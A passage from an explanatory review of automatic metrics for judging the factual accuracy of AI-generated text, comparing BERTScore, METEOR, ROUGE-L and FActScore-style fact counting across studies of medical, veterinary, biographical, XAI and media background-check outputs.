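The likely reason is that BERTScore represents words by their context, and opposites such as "increased" and "decreased" appear in much the same contexts. A conclusion that reverses the finding still names the same drug, disease and outcome in the same academic style.

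Ha and colleagues didn't test METEOR. It would lose a match for each word changed to reverse the meaning, so it might have dropped slightly where BERTScore stayed the same. But the false copy in the vaccine example still scored 0.92 on METEOR, and reversing a conclusion usually means changing only a few words.

There are also some doubts about the judges' scores. The rubric gives 0 to a conclusion that contradicts the published one and 1 to one that is substantially different, so averages around 1 suggest that some conclusions were only partly reversed. To validate the judges, nine people, among them pharmacists and biologists with about two years' experience, graded conclusions from 20 of the meta-analyses. Their grades correlated with the judges' at 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the model and condition, but none of those conclusions came from reversed evidence. The judges' grade for a single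 conclusion could also differ from the human grade by more than a point. None of this could plausibly account for a drop of 1.7 points in an average over 81 conclusions.

### Does a compressed scale matter?

Similarity scores are often criticized for having a narrow range, as BERTScore does in *MedMeta*. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the problem, reporting that automatic metrics shrink the differences people see between models by up to 28-fold.

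Ten AI systems, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, answered 62 open-ended questions on reasoning, mathematics, coding, conversation, safety and professional knowledge. For each question, experts wrote and reviewed a reference answer, aiming for 150 to 400 words. Forty-seven volunteers rated how faithful every system's answers were to the references, from 1 (completely unfaithful) to 5 (completely faithful), for a total of 29,140 ratings. The researchers converted each rating R into a deviation of (5 − R) / 4, so a 5 becomes 0 percent and a 1 becomes 100 percent.

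The automatic score combines similarity in meaning, shared words ("lexical overlap"), grammar, sentiment and length. It doesn't include METEOR, but its lexical overlap component is similar because both measure shared words.

| System | Human deviation (%) | Composite | Similarity in meaning | Lexical overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 47.0 | 0.708 | 0.833 | 0.286 |
| Gemini | 49.4 | 0.693 | 0.817 | 0.286 |
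| Llama | 77.6 | 0.668 | 0.768 | 0.280 |
| Mistral | 78.3 | 0.653 | 0.753 | 0.272 |
| Grok | 79.1 | 0.672 | 0.810 | 0.260 |
| Perplexity | 79.6 | 0.665 | 0.789 | 0.254 |
| Copilot | 79.9 | 0.678 | 0.777 | 0.294 |
| ChatGPT | 80.5 | 0.696 | 0.808 | 0.312 |
| DeepSeek | 80.5 | 0.689 | 0.812 | 0.304 |
| Qwen | 80.5 | 0.691 | 0.815 | 0.288 |

The ratio of 28 comes from a single pair of models, Claude and ChatGPT, which are 33.5 percentage points apart in human deviation and 1.2 points apart on the composite (33.5 / 1.2 is about 28). For Claude and Mistral, the gaps are 31.3 and 5.5 points, so the ratio is less than 6. For Gemini and ChatGPT, the ratio has no meaning because ChatGPT ranks ahead of Gemini on the composite.

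Compressing the gaps between systems' scores is a problem only if noise or bias in the metric is large enough to change their order. A metric that divided every human score by 28 would still rank all ten systems perfectly, and its correlation with the human scores would be 1.

Here the order does change. The volunteers rated Claude and Gemini far above the other eight, which are too close together to rank reliably, so a good metric should at least put Claude and Gemini on top. Similarity in meaning puts them there, although Gemini leads Qwen by only 0.002. The composite puts ChatGPT between Claude and Gemini. Lexical overlap puts ChatGPT first and Claude and Gemini in a tie for fifth, which is a bad sign for METEOR.

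For single answers, the composite's correlation with human deviation was 0.13, but it should be negative, since more similar answers should deviate less. This is probably partly because the researchers pooled the six subjects. Answers about professional knowledge had the highest average similarity and the highest deviation, while answers about safety had the lowest of both. These differences between subjects probably make the composite look worse than it is, whereas differences between datasets in *e-ViL* made METEOR look slightly better than it was.

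There are also reasons to doubt the study's human ratings. Eight of the ten systems got average ratings below 2, even in mathematics and coding, where current models are strong. Aledhari and colleagues acknowledge that a correct answer can get a poor rating if it differs from the reference in structure or emphasis, so their scale doesn't measure correctness. The researchers hid the systems' names during rating, but the blinding was weak because the volunteers had collected the answers themselves by typing each question into each system. The study is good evidence that similarity scores and these ratings disagree, but much weaker evidence about which better tracks factual accuracy.

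### Counting facts in veterinary answers

If overall similarity is a poor guide, an alternative is to compare texts fact by fact. *PETQA* (Kim, Ham and colleagues, 2026) does this for answers to Korean pet owners' questions about their dogs and cats. Veterinarians had posted the reference answers on a public question-and-answer site. Many of these answers resemble explanations because they give the probable cause of an animal's symptoms, though the owners were mostly asking for a diagnosis.

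Following FActScore, the researchers had a scorer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, split both the reference and the model's answer into atomic facts. Their factuality score is the F1 of factual precision and recall, averaged over all answers, with the veterinarian's answer as the source.

In one example, an owner asks about a discharge from a dog that seems to be in heat. The veterinarian says the cause is probably pyometra, a serious infection of the womb. One model answered that it was menstrual blood and recommended seeing a vet if the bleeding was heavy. Both texts discuss discharge and advise seeing a vet, so they share vocabulary, but a fact-based score has lower recall because the correct diagnosis is missing and lower precision because the model's diagnosis is wrong.

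Eighteen models answered 2,000 text questions. GPT-4.1 had the highest factuality score, 0.569, and larger models were generally more factual than smaller ones from the same family. ROUGE-L and BERTScore showed no such pattern. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, ranked second on ROUGE-L but second to last on factuality. Across all 18 models, the rank correlation between ROUGE-L and factuality comes to about 0.31.

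Kim and colleagues compared the fact-based score with human factuality scores. The Pearson correlation was 0.41 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the scorer model, 0.41 with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and only 0.15 with GPT-4o-mini, so the same method can be moderately informative or nearly useless depending on the scorer model. Even 0.41 is no higher than METEOR's correlation with human ratings on the simplest image questions, though the tasks are too different for a fair comparison. Kim and colleagues don't report how ROUGE-L or BERTScore correlate with the same human scores, so their results don't show whether the fact-based score deserves more trust than ROUGE-L for these answers.

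The score also depends on the references. A veterinary expert checked 100 of them and found 85 correct. When a reference is wrong, a model with the right answer loses both precision and recall. Ranking the models on only the correct references gave almost the same order (rank correlation 0.94), so these errors had little effect on the comparison between models. A bigger problem is that precision measures faithfulness to the reference, which can differ a lot from factual correctness when the reference is a short post by a busy vet. Precision was lower than recall in 26 of 29 comparisons, probably in part because the models added accurate advice.

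When Kim and colleagues trained 14 of the models on about 6,000 other veterinarians' answers, ROUGE-L and BERTScore on text questions rose for all 14, but factuality fell for 11 and rose for only two. Qwen3-8B, for example, rose from 0.294 to 0.337 on ROUGE-L and fell from 0.514 to 0.471 on factuality. On questions with a photograph, Qwen3-VL-8B gained 0.035 on ROUGE-L and lost 0.144 on factuality.

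The researchers read 100 answers from one of the trained models and found that they had become shorter, more generic and more cautious. The models had picked up the veterinarians' style but not their knowledge. This imitation raised a word-overlap score while factuality fell, whereas with GPT-3.5's fact-checking justifications, imitation of style was only a suspicion.

However, shorter answers cover fewer of the reference's facts, which lowers F1 without making anything in the answer false. The trained models may therefore have lost more information than accuracy. A vague answer that omits the diagnosis is still worse for a pet owner, but ROUGE-L scored it as an improvement.

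### Experts and lay readers disagree about accuracy

People don't always agree on which explanation is accurate, although all of these comparisons treat human judgement as the standard. For *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (2025), Feustel, Rach and colleagues asked nine AI experts and 11 laypeople to rate explanations from a chat system. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) The system explains predictions, such as that a loan is risky or that someone has a high risk of diabetes, and users can ask follow-up questions.

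The raters saw 20 exchanges, each with two replies. One was the system's original reply, built from a fixed template, and the other came from an OpenAI language model given the same information. For accuracy, the raters scored their agreement with the statement "The information is accurate and grounded in the given context and data" from 1 to 5. They were told to count any claim not found in that context as incorrect, however plausible it sounded.

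The experts rated the templates 4.54 for accuracy and the language model 3.82, while the laypeople rated them 3.59 and 3.79. Feustel and colleagues say that lay readers found the language model more accurate, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42). It's safer to say that the experts found the language model less accurate and the laypeople saw no clear difference.

Expert ratings dropped most for explanations of feature importance, which describe how much each input, such as income or age, pushed the prediction up or down. The experts rated the templates 4.55 and the language model 2.35. The original system showed these contributions in a bar chart, which the designers had flipped so that positive bars always meant a good outcome for the user. The prompt described this, but the language model sometimes followed the usual convention and reversed the direction of an effect.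 This kind of error barely changes a word-overlap score, since "raised" and "lowered" differ by one word. Laypeople also rated the language model's explanations lower, at 3.29 against 3.91 for the templates, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

Both groups rated the language model much higher for coherence, plausibility and usefulness. The experts gave it 4.49 for plausibility and the templates 3.74, although they found its explanations less accurate. A metric could therefore correlate well with human ratings of plausibility or usefulness and still score fluent mistakes highly. The ratings in *e-ViL* are closer to these qualities than to accuracy, because raters judged whether an explanation justified an answer.

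Raters also agreed least about accuracy. Feustel and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. For accuracy, alpha was 0.02 among experts and 0.04 among laypeople, compared with 0.56 and 0.42 for usefulness, even though they used only the three most consistent raters in each group. If two experts barely agree, no metric can correlate highly with both, so a low correlation may be due to the raters' disagreement.

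Each expert average rests on about 125 ratings, so it is more trustworthy than a single rating. But those ratings came from nine people who each scored many replies, so the p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. Technical faults also hid the bar charts from some participants and left some ratings missing, so the researchers had to recruit extra raters. The difference for feature importance is large enough to hold despite these problems. When the laypeople had to choose between the two replies, they preferred the language model's, even for feature importance.

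## FActScore: checking biographies one fact at a time

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced FActScore to check biographies, and Kim and colleagues later adapted it for veterinary answers. It splits texts into atomic facts because a single sentence often mixes truth and error. ChatGPT's biographies averaged 4.4 facts per sentence, and in 40 percent of the sentences Wikipedia supported only some of the facts. A single verdict on such a sentence would be too harsh or too lenient.

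The automatic version has four steps:

1. A language model splits each sentence into atomic facts.
2. For each fact, a search program finds the five best-matching passages in the person's Wikipedia article.
3. A second language model reads the passages and the fact and answers "True or False?"
4. The share of facts that get the answer "True" is the score.

As a formula, for a biography y:

- f(y) = (number of facts in y that the source supports) / (number of facts in y)
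- FActScore of a model = average of f(y) over all the biographies it writes

If a model declines to write a biography, that request drops out of the average.

The formula assumes that whether the source supports a fact is beyond dispute, that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because names, dates and jobs mostly fit these assumptions. They warn against using the score where facts are nuanced or debatable, as they are in many explanations.

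Even biographies sometimes break the first assumption. In about 70 percent of the cases where two human checkers disagreed about a fact, there was no clear right answer. For example, it's debatable whether Wikipedia supports the statement that Gerhard Fischer was an inventor. His article is titled "Gerhard Fischer (inventor)", but the metal detector he is known for already existed.

### One sentence from a biography

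In one biography, a single sentence credits Ylona Garcia with appearances on *Maalaala Mo Kaya*, *Wansapanataym Presents* and *ASAP*, and spells out the last name as All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party. It contains eight atomic facts, which human checkers labelled as follows:

| Atomic fact | Label |
|---|---|
| Garcia has been on several television programmes | Supported |
| Garcia was on *ASAP* | Supported |
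| The name *ASAP* is short for All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party | Supported |
| *ASAP* is a television programme | Supported |
| Garcia was on *Wansapanataym Presents* | Not supported |
| *Wansapanataym Presents* is a television programme | Irrelevant |
| Garcia was on *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | Not supported |
| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a television programme | Irrelevant |

The last label, "irrelevant," covers facts that don't belong in the biography. For example, if Garcia wasn't in a show, it doesn't matter what kind of show it is. Irrelevant facts still count in the denominator, so the sentence scores 4/8, or 50 percent. Leaving them out would raise the score to 4/6, or 67 percent.

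Min and colleagues had freelancers check AI-written biographies of 183 people. The biographies came from InstructGPT and ChatGPT, both made by OpenAI, and Perplexity AI, which searches the web before answering. InstructGPT generated a first draft of the atomic facts, one group of freelancers corrected them, and a second group with fact-checking experience labelled them. Each biography cost about $4 to check. When two people checked the same biography, they agreed on 88 to 96 percent of the facts, depending on the system.

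InstructGPT scored 42.5 percent, ChatGPT 58.3 and Perplexity AI 71.5. ChatGPT's score fell from 80 percent for the most famous people to 16 percent for the most obscure. Perplexity AI lost many points for irrelevant facts, often because it had copied search results about something else. Excluding those facts would raise its score to about 85 percent.

A fact that Wikipedia doesn't support can still be true. Min and colleagues searched the rest of the web for 30 unsupported facts from ChatGPT's biographies of obscure people and found support for three, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere. This suggests that, for biographies, checking against Wikipedia is a fairly good substitute for checking against the wider web.

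### How close the automatic scores came

To replace the human checkers, Min and colleagues tried two scorer models, ChatGPT and Inst-LLaMA, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Each judged the facts either from memory or with the Wikipedia passages. The researchers also tried a word test, which hides each word of a fact in turn and estimates from Wikipedia how likely that word is. In the combined versions, a fact counts as supported only if it passes both checks. The columns show the scores, in percent, for each system's biographies:

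| Checker | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | Perplexity AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| Inst-LLaMA, memory | 49.6 | 50.5 | 36.8 |
| Inst-LLaMA, passages | 56.6 | 75.4 | 71.6 |
| Word test alone | 57.3 | 72.0 | 72.9 |
| Inst-LLaMA, passages and word test | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| ChatGPT, memory | 82.1 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| ChatGPT, passages | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| ChatGPT, passages and word test | 37.3 | 53.6 | 62.8 |

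The error below 2 percentage points that Min and colleagues report depends on choosing the best checker separately for each system. No single checker came within 2 points of the human scores for all three systems. Inst-LLaMA with both checks almost exactly matched the human score for ChatGPT's biographies but was 9.9 points too low for Perplexity AI's. Someone evaluating a new model can't choose a checker this way because they have no human score to compare it with.

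A checker can also get the average score nearly right while judging individual facts badly. Tossing a coin for every fact would give every system a score of about 50 percent, within 9 points of the scores human annotators gave InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

ChatGPT was better than Inst-LLaMA at judging single facts. When checking biographies written by ChatGPT, it had an F1 of 0.80 for finding unsupported facts with the passages, compared with 0.71 for Inst-LLaMA with both checks. But ChatGPT's mistakes were mostly accepting facts that Wikipedia doesn't support, so its average score was too high. Inst-LLaMA made more mistakes, but they cancelled out. The best checker for ranking models may therefore not be the best for showing readers which sentences to distrust.

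Min and colleagues looked at 30 of ChatGPT's mistakes. For 70 percent of them, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence for or against the claim. A checker may have to read the whole article, for example, to establish that an actor wasn't in a film.

The choice of checker mattered much less for rankings. Min and colleagues scored biographies of 500 other people, written by 12 language models and human writers. The scores from ChatGPT with passages and from Inst-LLaMA with both checks correlated at 0.99.

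### Replacing the scorer with open models

The original method depends on commercial models for at least one step. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, tested four open models as replacements for extracting and checking facts. To test extraction, they used BERTScore to compare each model's atomic facts with the human-corrected ones. To test checking, they had each model label the human-corrected facts. The last column adds up the three differences from the human scores.

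| Model | Extraction (BERTScore) | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | Perplexity AI | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 | – |
| Gemma | 0.867 | 48.8 | 60.0 | 67.3 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.813 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 62.5 | 13.4 |
| Qwen | 0.619 | 42.8 | 49.7 | 52.6 | 27.8 |
| Olmo | 0.864 | 67.1 | 78.4 | 82.4 | 55.6 |

All four models put the three systems in the right order, but their scores for the same facts differ by up to 30 points. Olmo was among the best at extracting facts but by far the worst at checking them, because it accepted too many. Qwen scored low on extraction partly because it wrote out its reasoning along with the facts.

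The extraction scores are weaker evidence than the checking scores. BERTScore didn't detect reversed findings in *MedMeta*, so it could also miss an extracted fact that means the opposite of the original. Lage and Ostermann also matched facts by taking the most similar pair, which barely penalizes a model for leaving facts out.

They recommend Olmo for extraction, since its training data are public, and Gemma for checking. On ten models' biographies, this pair's scores correlated above 0.99 with those of both original versions but were much lower. GPT-4's biographies scored 73.1 with ChatGPT as the checker, 59.9 with Inst-LLaMA and the word test, and 50.1 with the open pair. The share of GPT-4's facts judged unsupported therefore ranges from about a quarter to a half, depending on the scorer models.

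Extraction probably caused much of the drop. When Gemma checked human-corrected facts from ChatGPT's biographies, the score was 60.0, close to the human score of 58.3. When Olmo extracted the facts from another set of ChatGPT's biographies, the score was 46.5, compared with 71.6 and 60.4 for the original versions of FActScore.

### Three ways to split a sentence

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, studied the extraction step on its own. One of their examples is the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was a mathematician and philosopher, but he was English and didn't review food. The score depends on how the extractor divides the sentence:

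| Extracted facts | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| He was a mathematician. He was a philosopher. He was a food critic. He was French. | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| He was a French mathematician. He was a philosopher and food critic. | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| He was a mathematician. | 1 of 1 | 100% |

The second extractor leaves true and false information in the same fact, and the third misses the errors altogether.

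Wanner and colleagues applied six methods of splitting text into facts to the biographies that Min and colleagues had collected from 12 models. The FActScores changed with the method, even though the biographies and the checker stayed the same. The researchers compared the methods by counting how many extracted facts per biography the original sentences supported. Their own method produced 42.3, FActScore's about 32, and the coarsest 20.0. For their method, they gave the model examples they had split by hand until each fact stated one property of a thing or one relation between two things, an idea from the philosopher Bertrand Russell.

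This most fine-grained method also gave lower FActScores than most of the others. The same text can therefore score lower when it is examined more closely, so comparing scores across papers is risky unless the papers used the same extractor.

Extractors also produce facts that aren't in the biography. One method, based on grammatical analysis, turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil" and a sentence about university degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". The source sentences supported only 86 percent of the facts it extracted. FActScore then counts the extractor's mistakes as errors in the biography. Wanner and colleagues recommend checking every extracted fact against its source sentence before scoring and dropping those that fail. This raised the FActScore in 80 of 84 comparisons.

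The checking step causes similar problems outside biographies. *MedScore* (2025) compares several splitting methods on medical answers and reports that the factuality score changes greatly with the verification method.

### FActScore on explanations

In *Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation*, Fichtel, Prange and Wachsmuth (2026) applied FActScore to a model's explanations of science questions such as "How does DNA work?" They used activation steering to tailor each explanation to one of 11 groups, such as philosophers or game developers. This method adds numbers to the model's internal state while it writes, which pushes the text towards a chosen style or subject.

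Fichtel and colleagues followed Lage and Ostermann in using Olmo to extract facts and Gemma to check them against Wikipedia. When the steering was too strong, the model wrote nonsense, and Olmo found no facts in it. FActScore is undefined for such a text because it divides by the number of facts. The software had no rule for this case, so Fichtel and colleagues set the score to zero.

Giving nonsensical explanations a zero is sensible, because leaving them out, as FActScore does with refusals, would have made the methods that produced them look better than they are. But a low average could now mean false statements, garbled text or both.

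The table compares three methods using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Tailoring is the probability that a trained classifier assigns to the intended group. Nine experts, three each from biology, philosophy and game development, rated plausibility from 1 to 5 on a sample of 50 questions, half of them from the science set.

| Method | Tailoring | FActScore | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.128 | 0.322 | 4.56 |
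| Earlier steering method | 0.694 | 0.126 | 2.75 |
| New steering method, with group traits in the prompt | 0.442 | 0.225 | 3.87 |

FActScore gives the same order as the experts, which is some evidence that it works on explanations. Its absolute scores are harder to believe. The experts found the explanations generated with a prompt alone highly plausible, but only a third of the facts in them counted as supported under FActScore. Plausible explanations can be inaccurate, as the study of dialogue explanations showed, but it's unlikely that two thirds of the facts in ordinary science explanations were false. Fichtel and colleagues interpret only the relative differences.

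Even the relative differences may be partly unfair to tailored explanations, which probably contain more analogies than generic ones. For game developers, the steered model compared DNA to the code that defines how a game behaves. That comparison isn't false, but Wikipedia's article on DNA is unlikely to support it, so it may lower the score. The metric can't account for the whole difference, though, because the experts also rated the steered explanations lower.

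FActScore also needs a Wikipedia article to check against. Fichtel and colleagues had another 600 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, but they didn't compute FActScore for them because some, such as why quicksand was so common in films, had no matching article. "Why" questions often span several articles or fit none, whereas a biography almost always has an obvious match.

### True facts in a false biography

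Checking facts one at a time can miss errors in how those facts fit together. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked Llama-2-13b-chat for a biography of Dick Hanley. Wikipedia lists two Dick Hanleys, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970. The model combined them into one man, with the swimmer's birth and the football figure's death. Wikipedia supports each fact for one Hanley or the other, so the biography gets a FActScore of 100 percent.

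To fix this, D-FActScore adds two steps between extraction and checking. It first groups the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia article that best fits each group and checks the whole group against that article alone. If it matches the Hanley biography with the swimmer's article, it now marks the date of death as wrong.

Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that several people share, gave models Wikipedia passages retrieved for each name, and asked for biographies. Human annotators then scored 100 biographies from each of three models both ways:

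| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9 | 83.2 |

Llama and Tulu swap ranks because Llama was better at copying sentences from the passages, which FActScore rewards, but worse at distinguishing between people. This is more serious than a shift in every model's score, because FActScore usually ranks models correctly. But Chiang and Lee chose names that are easily confused, so their results don't show how often ordinary biographies have this problem.

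The automatic version of D-FActScore also ranks Tulu above Llama, though it overestimates Llama's score by 8 points. Across all 300 biographies, its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.75, which is high for single texts.

Grouping facts by person doesn't help with faulty reasoning. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, and if the extractor returns only those two, the sentence gets a perfect score. They leave this problem to future work. It would rarely matter in a biography, but an explanation depends on how its facts are connected. METEOR had a similar weakness, since it barely penalized an explanation that reversed cause and effect.

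An extractor could keep the causal link as a separate fact ("Mount Fuji's height causes Tokyo's population"), and a good checker would reject it. But a strict checker would also reject valid inferences that no source states explicitly, as with the vaccination claim in *AVeriTeC*.

### Precision rewards saying little

FActScore measures precision, so it does not penalize omissions. A biography that consists only of "Mary I was Queen of England" scores 100 percent. In a more realistic example from Min and colleagues, a model's biography of Mary says that she lost her place in the succession but never explains how she became queen. Its precision is high because everything it says is accurate. Min and colleagues suggest reporting FActScore together with the number of facts per text and the share of requests that a model declines. The number of facts per biography ranges from 17 for Alpaca 65B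 to 61 for GPT-4.

A count of facts doesn't show whether the important ones are there. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, measure that more directly. They take a set of background texts on the question, identify the relevant facts, and calculate:

comprehensiveness = covered facts / (covered facts + missing facts)

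This is factual recall with the background texts as the reference. They compared three ways of finding the covered and missing facts:

- **Entailment:** a language model splits the answer and the background texts into atomic facts, discards irrelevant ones, and decides for each pair whether one fact implies the other. A background fact is covered if something in the answer implies it.
- **Questions:** a model writes questions about the content, answers them once from the answer and once from the background texts, and compares the results.
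- **End to end:** a model reads everything at once and lists the covered and missing facts.

When Dejl and colleagues checked 50 outputs by hand, the simplest method, end-to-end, did best. Its lists of covered and missing facts were completely correct in 88 percent of cases, compared with 66 percent for the question-based method and 48 percent for the entailment method. The entailment method probably did worst because it judges each pair of facts without the surrounding text. Splitting a text into small pieces makes each check simpler but can remove information the check needs.

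However, the end-to-end method depends more on which model does the scoring. Dejl and colleagues tested five scorers on two datasets in which they knew roughly how complete each answer was. The share of results that matched what they knew varied more across scorers for the end-to-end method (standard deviation 0.044) than for the question method (0.009).

They then applied both methods to real explanations, which five models had written in answer to 500 questions from the Reddit forum for simple explanations. Both methods ranked gpt-oss-120b first and Qwen 2.5 72B last. But gpt-oss-120b scored 0.71 with the question method and 0.83 with the end-to-end method, probably because the question method counts more small details. As with FActScore, the order of the best and worst models is more reliable than the scores themselves.

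Recall can unfairly penalize an explanation for omitting a minor detail, or even for omitting a false statement found in one of the background texts. Dejl and colleagues filter out irrelevant facts but don't assess how reliable the sources are, so the metric depends on having good sources.

### Which facts matter

FActScore weights every fact equally, so in the sentence about Ylona Garcia, spelling out the name *ASAP* counts as much as her appearance in the show. Equal weighting can be a bigger problem in explanations, since a veterinary answer with nine correct statements and a wrong diagnosis would score 90 percent. Adding trivial true statements can also raise the score.

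*T-FIX* (Havaldar, You et al., 2026) scores claims by whether an expert would consider them relevant. Its benchmark contains 700 cases from seven tasks, including predicting sepsis from hospital records and classifying supernovae. For each task, specialists approved a list of criteria they use themselves. One criterion for sepsis is that people over 65 are at greater risk.

A scorer model, GPT-5-mini, splits the explanation into claims and discards those that the case data don't support or that don't help explain the prediction. It then groups the remaining claims by criterion and labels each group as a complete match (1 point), a partial match (0.5) or no match (0). Each remaining claim gets the highest score among its groups, and discarded claims get 0. The final score is the average over all claims.

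For the age criterion, "The patient is at risk as they are 72 years old" gets 1 point, as does a claim that a 37-year-old is not at risk. A claim that a 64-year-old is at risk may get only half a point, because 64 is below the threshold.

Grouping also lets the scorer consider claims together. Suppose an explanation correctly says that a patient is 72, has a fever, is breathing fast and seems calm. FActScore would give it 100 percent if the hospital record were the source. In T-FIX, the age earns 1 point. The fever and fast breathing can earn 1 point each because together they meet another criterion, which requires at least two symptoms from a list. The calmness earns nothing, so the score is 75 percent.

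T-FIX still gives equal weight to every claim that fully matches a criterion, even if specialists consider one criterion far more important than another. Because the score is an average over the claims in the text, an explanation that mentions only the patient's age could score 100 percent, so T-FIX needs a measure of recall as much as FActScore does.

The labels seem reasonably accurate. In a check of 35 explanations, annotators rated average accuracy at 0.94 for claim extraction, 0.87 for filtering and grouping, and 0.92 for final scoring. But the annotators were doctoral students in machine learning who had all co-written the paper. Their agreement on the last two steps was also modest, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.40. The specialists reviewed 10 to 20 claims per dataset and mostly agreed with the labels, but they also found errors, including a case where the system treated 30 as an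 advanced age.

Havaldar and colleagues found mostly weak or insignificant correlations between a model's T-FIX scores and the accuracy of its predictions. An explanation can include the facts a doctor would look at and still support the wrong answer.

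## Media background checks: METEOR and fact counts rank the models differently

Kim and colleagues compared fact counts with ROUGE-L and BERTScore on veterinary answers but didn't compute METEOR. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) reports both METEOR and fact counts for the same media background checks. These are short accounts of a news outlet's history, ownership, funding, political bias and record with fact-checkers. They resemble explanations because they give reasons for trusting or distrusting the outlet, though some never reach a verdict.

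*Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (Schlichtkrull, 2024) introduced the task. The references are 6,709 background checks from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website where volunteers assess news outlets. Nichols and colleagues randomly selected 200 of the outlets and collected 21,921 web documents about them.

Eight language models wrote a background check for each outlet in two ways. Without retrieval, a model received only the outlet's name and instructions to write a brief list and leave out unknown information. With retrieval, a search program then found relevant passages in the documents, and the model used them one at a time to add to its list, under instructions not to delete anything.

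### Counting facts with 42 templates

The scorer, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, extracts atomic facts from the reference by filling in 42 templates, such as "[blank] founded [outlet]" or "[outlet] relies on donations for revenue". It then labels each fact true, false or undecided, once according to the reference and once according to the model's text. This method adapts FActScore, but it starts from the facts in the reference instead of those in the model's text.

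- fact recall = share of the facts that both texts support
- error rate = share of the facts on which the two texts contradict each other

For example, the reference for Rebel News names Ezra Levant as a founder and lists subscriptions and donations among the outlet's sources of income. Suppose a model's answer names Levant as a founder, denies that the outlet takes donations and doesn't mention subscriptions. Over these three facts, its fact recall and error rate are both 1/3. The missing fact lowers recall but doesn't count as an error.

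The error rate covers only what the reference mentions, so it misses an invented journalism prize if the reference doesn't discuss prizes. A low error rate is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than high factual precision would be.

Schlichtkrull tested the method by scoring the references against themselves. Fact recall was 84.1 percent and the error rate was 3.4 percent, whereas a perfect scorer would give 100 percent and zero. The templates also cover only 59.8 percent of the facts in the references.

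### The results for 16 systems

The table lists the eight models with and without retrieval, from the highest METEOR score to the lowest. Length is in tokens, the words and word pieces that language models process.

| System | METEOR | Length | Fact recall (%) | Error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, retrieval | 0.239 | 683 | 27.8 | 5.5 |
| Mistral-7B, retrieval | 0.227 | 481 | 27.5 | 10.4 |
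| Mistral-7B | 0.223 | 384 | 28.1 | 10.5 |
| Qwen-3-32B, retrieval | 0.194 | 441 | 26.2 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, retrieval | 0.184 | 342 | 29.9 | 9.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.182 | 324 | 24.8 | 4.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, retrieval | 0.169 | 322 | 29.0 | 9.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, retrieval | 0.168 | 393 | 24.6 | 7.6 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.167 | 294 | 24.9 | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, retrieval | 0.160 | 201 | 28.2 | 8.1 |
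| GPT-4o-mini | 0.158 | 249 | 28.3 | 8.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, retrieval | 0.123 | 215 | 27.0 | 7.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.121 | 124 | 26.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.108 | 176 | 24.5 | 6.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.105 | 160 | 26.7 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.097 | 115 | 29.0 | 9.7 |

Among the systems without retrieval, Mistral-7B has the highest METEOR score (0.223) and Llama-3.3-70B the lowest (0.097). But Llama has slightly higher fact recall and a slightly lower error rate than Mistral, whose error rate is the highest in the whole table. The clearest difference between the two is that Mistral's texts are more than three times as long.

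GPT-5-mini has the lowest error rate, partly because its output agrees with or contradicts the reference on fewer facts. Without retrieval, it does so on 30 percent of the facts, compared with 39 percent for Mistral. It also contradicts the reference on a smaller share of those facts, 16 percent compared with 27 percent for Mistral.

Nichols and colleagues don't report how the metrics correlate with each other, but the published averages are enough to compute it. These are the Pearson correlations between METEOR and the other three columns:

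| METEOR and | All 16 systems | 8 without retrieval | 8 with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Fact recall | 0.15 | -0.02 | 0.10 |
| Error rate | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

METEOR mostly tracks length here and is almost unrelated to either fact count. Each model appears twice, so the 16 rows aren't independent, but the pattern is the same when each model counts once.

ROUGE-L depends much less on length, with a correlation of 0.20. It correlates better with fact recall than METEOR does, at 0.42, but it also correlates with the error rate, at 0.48, so systems with higher ROUGE-L scores tend to get more of the reference's facts right and also more of them wrong.

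### Why METEOR rises with length

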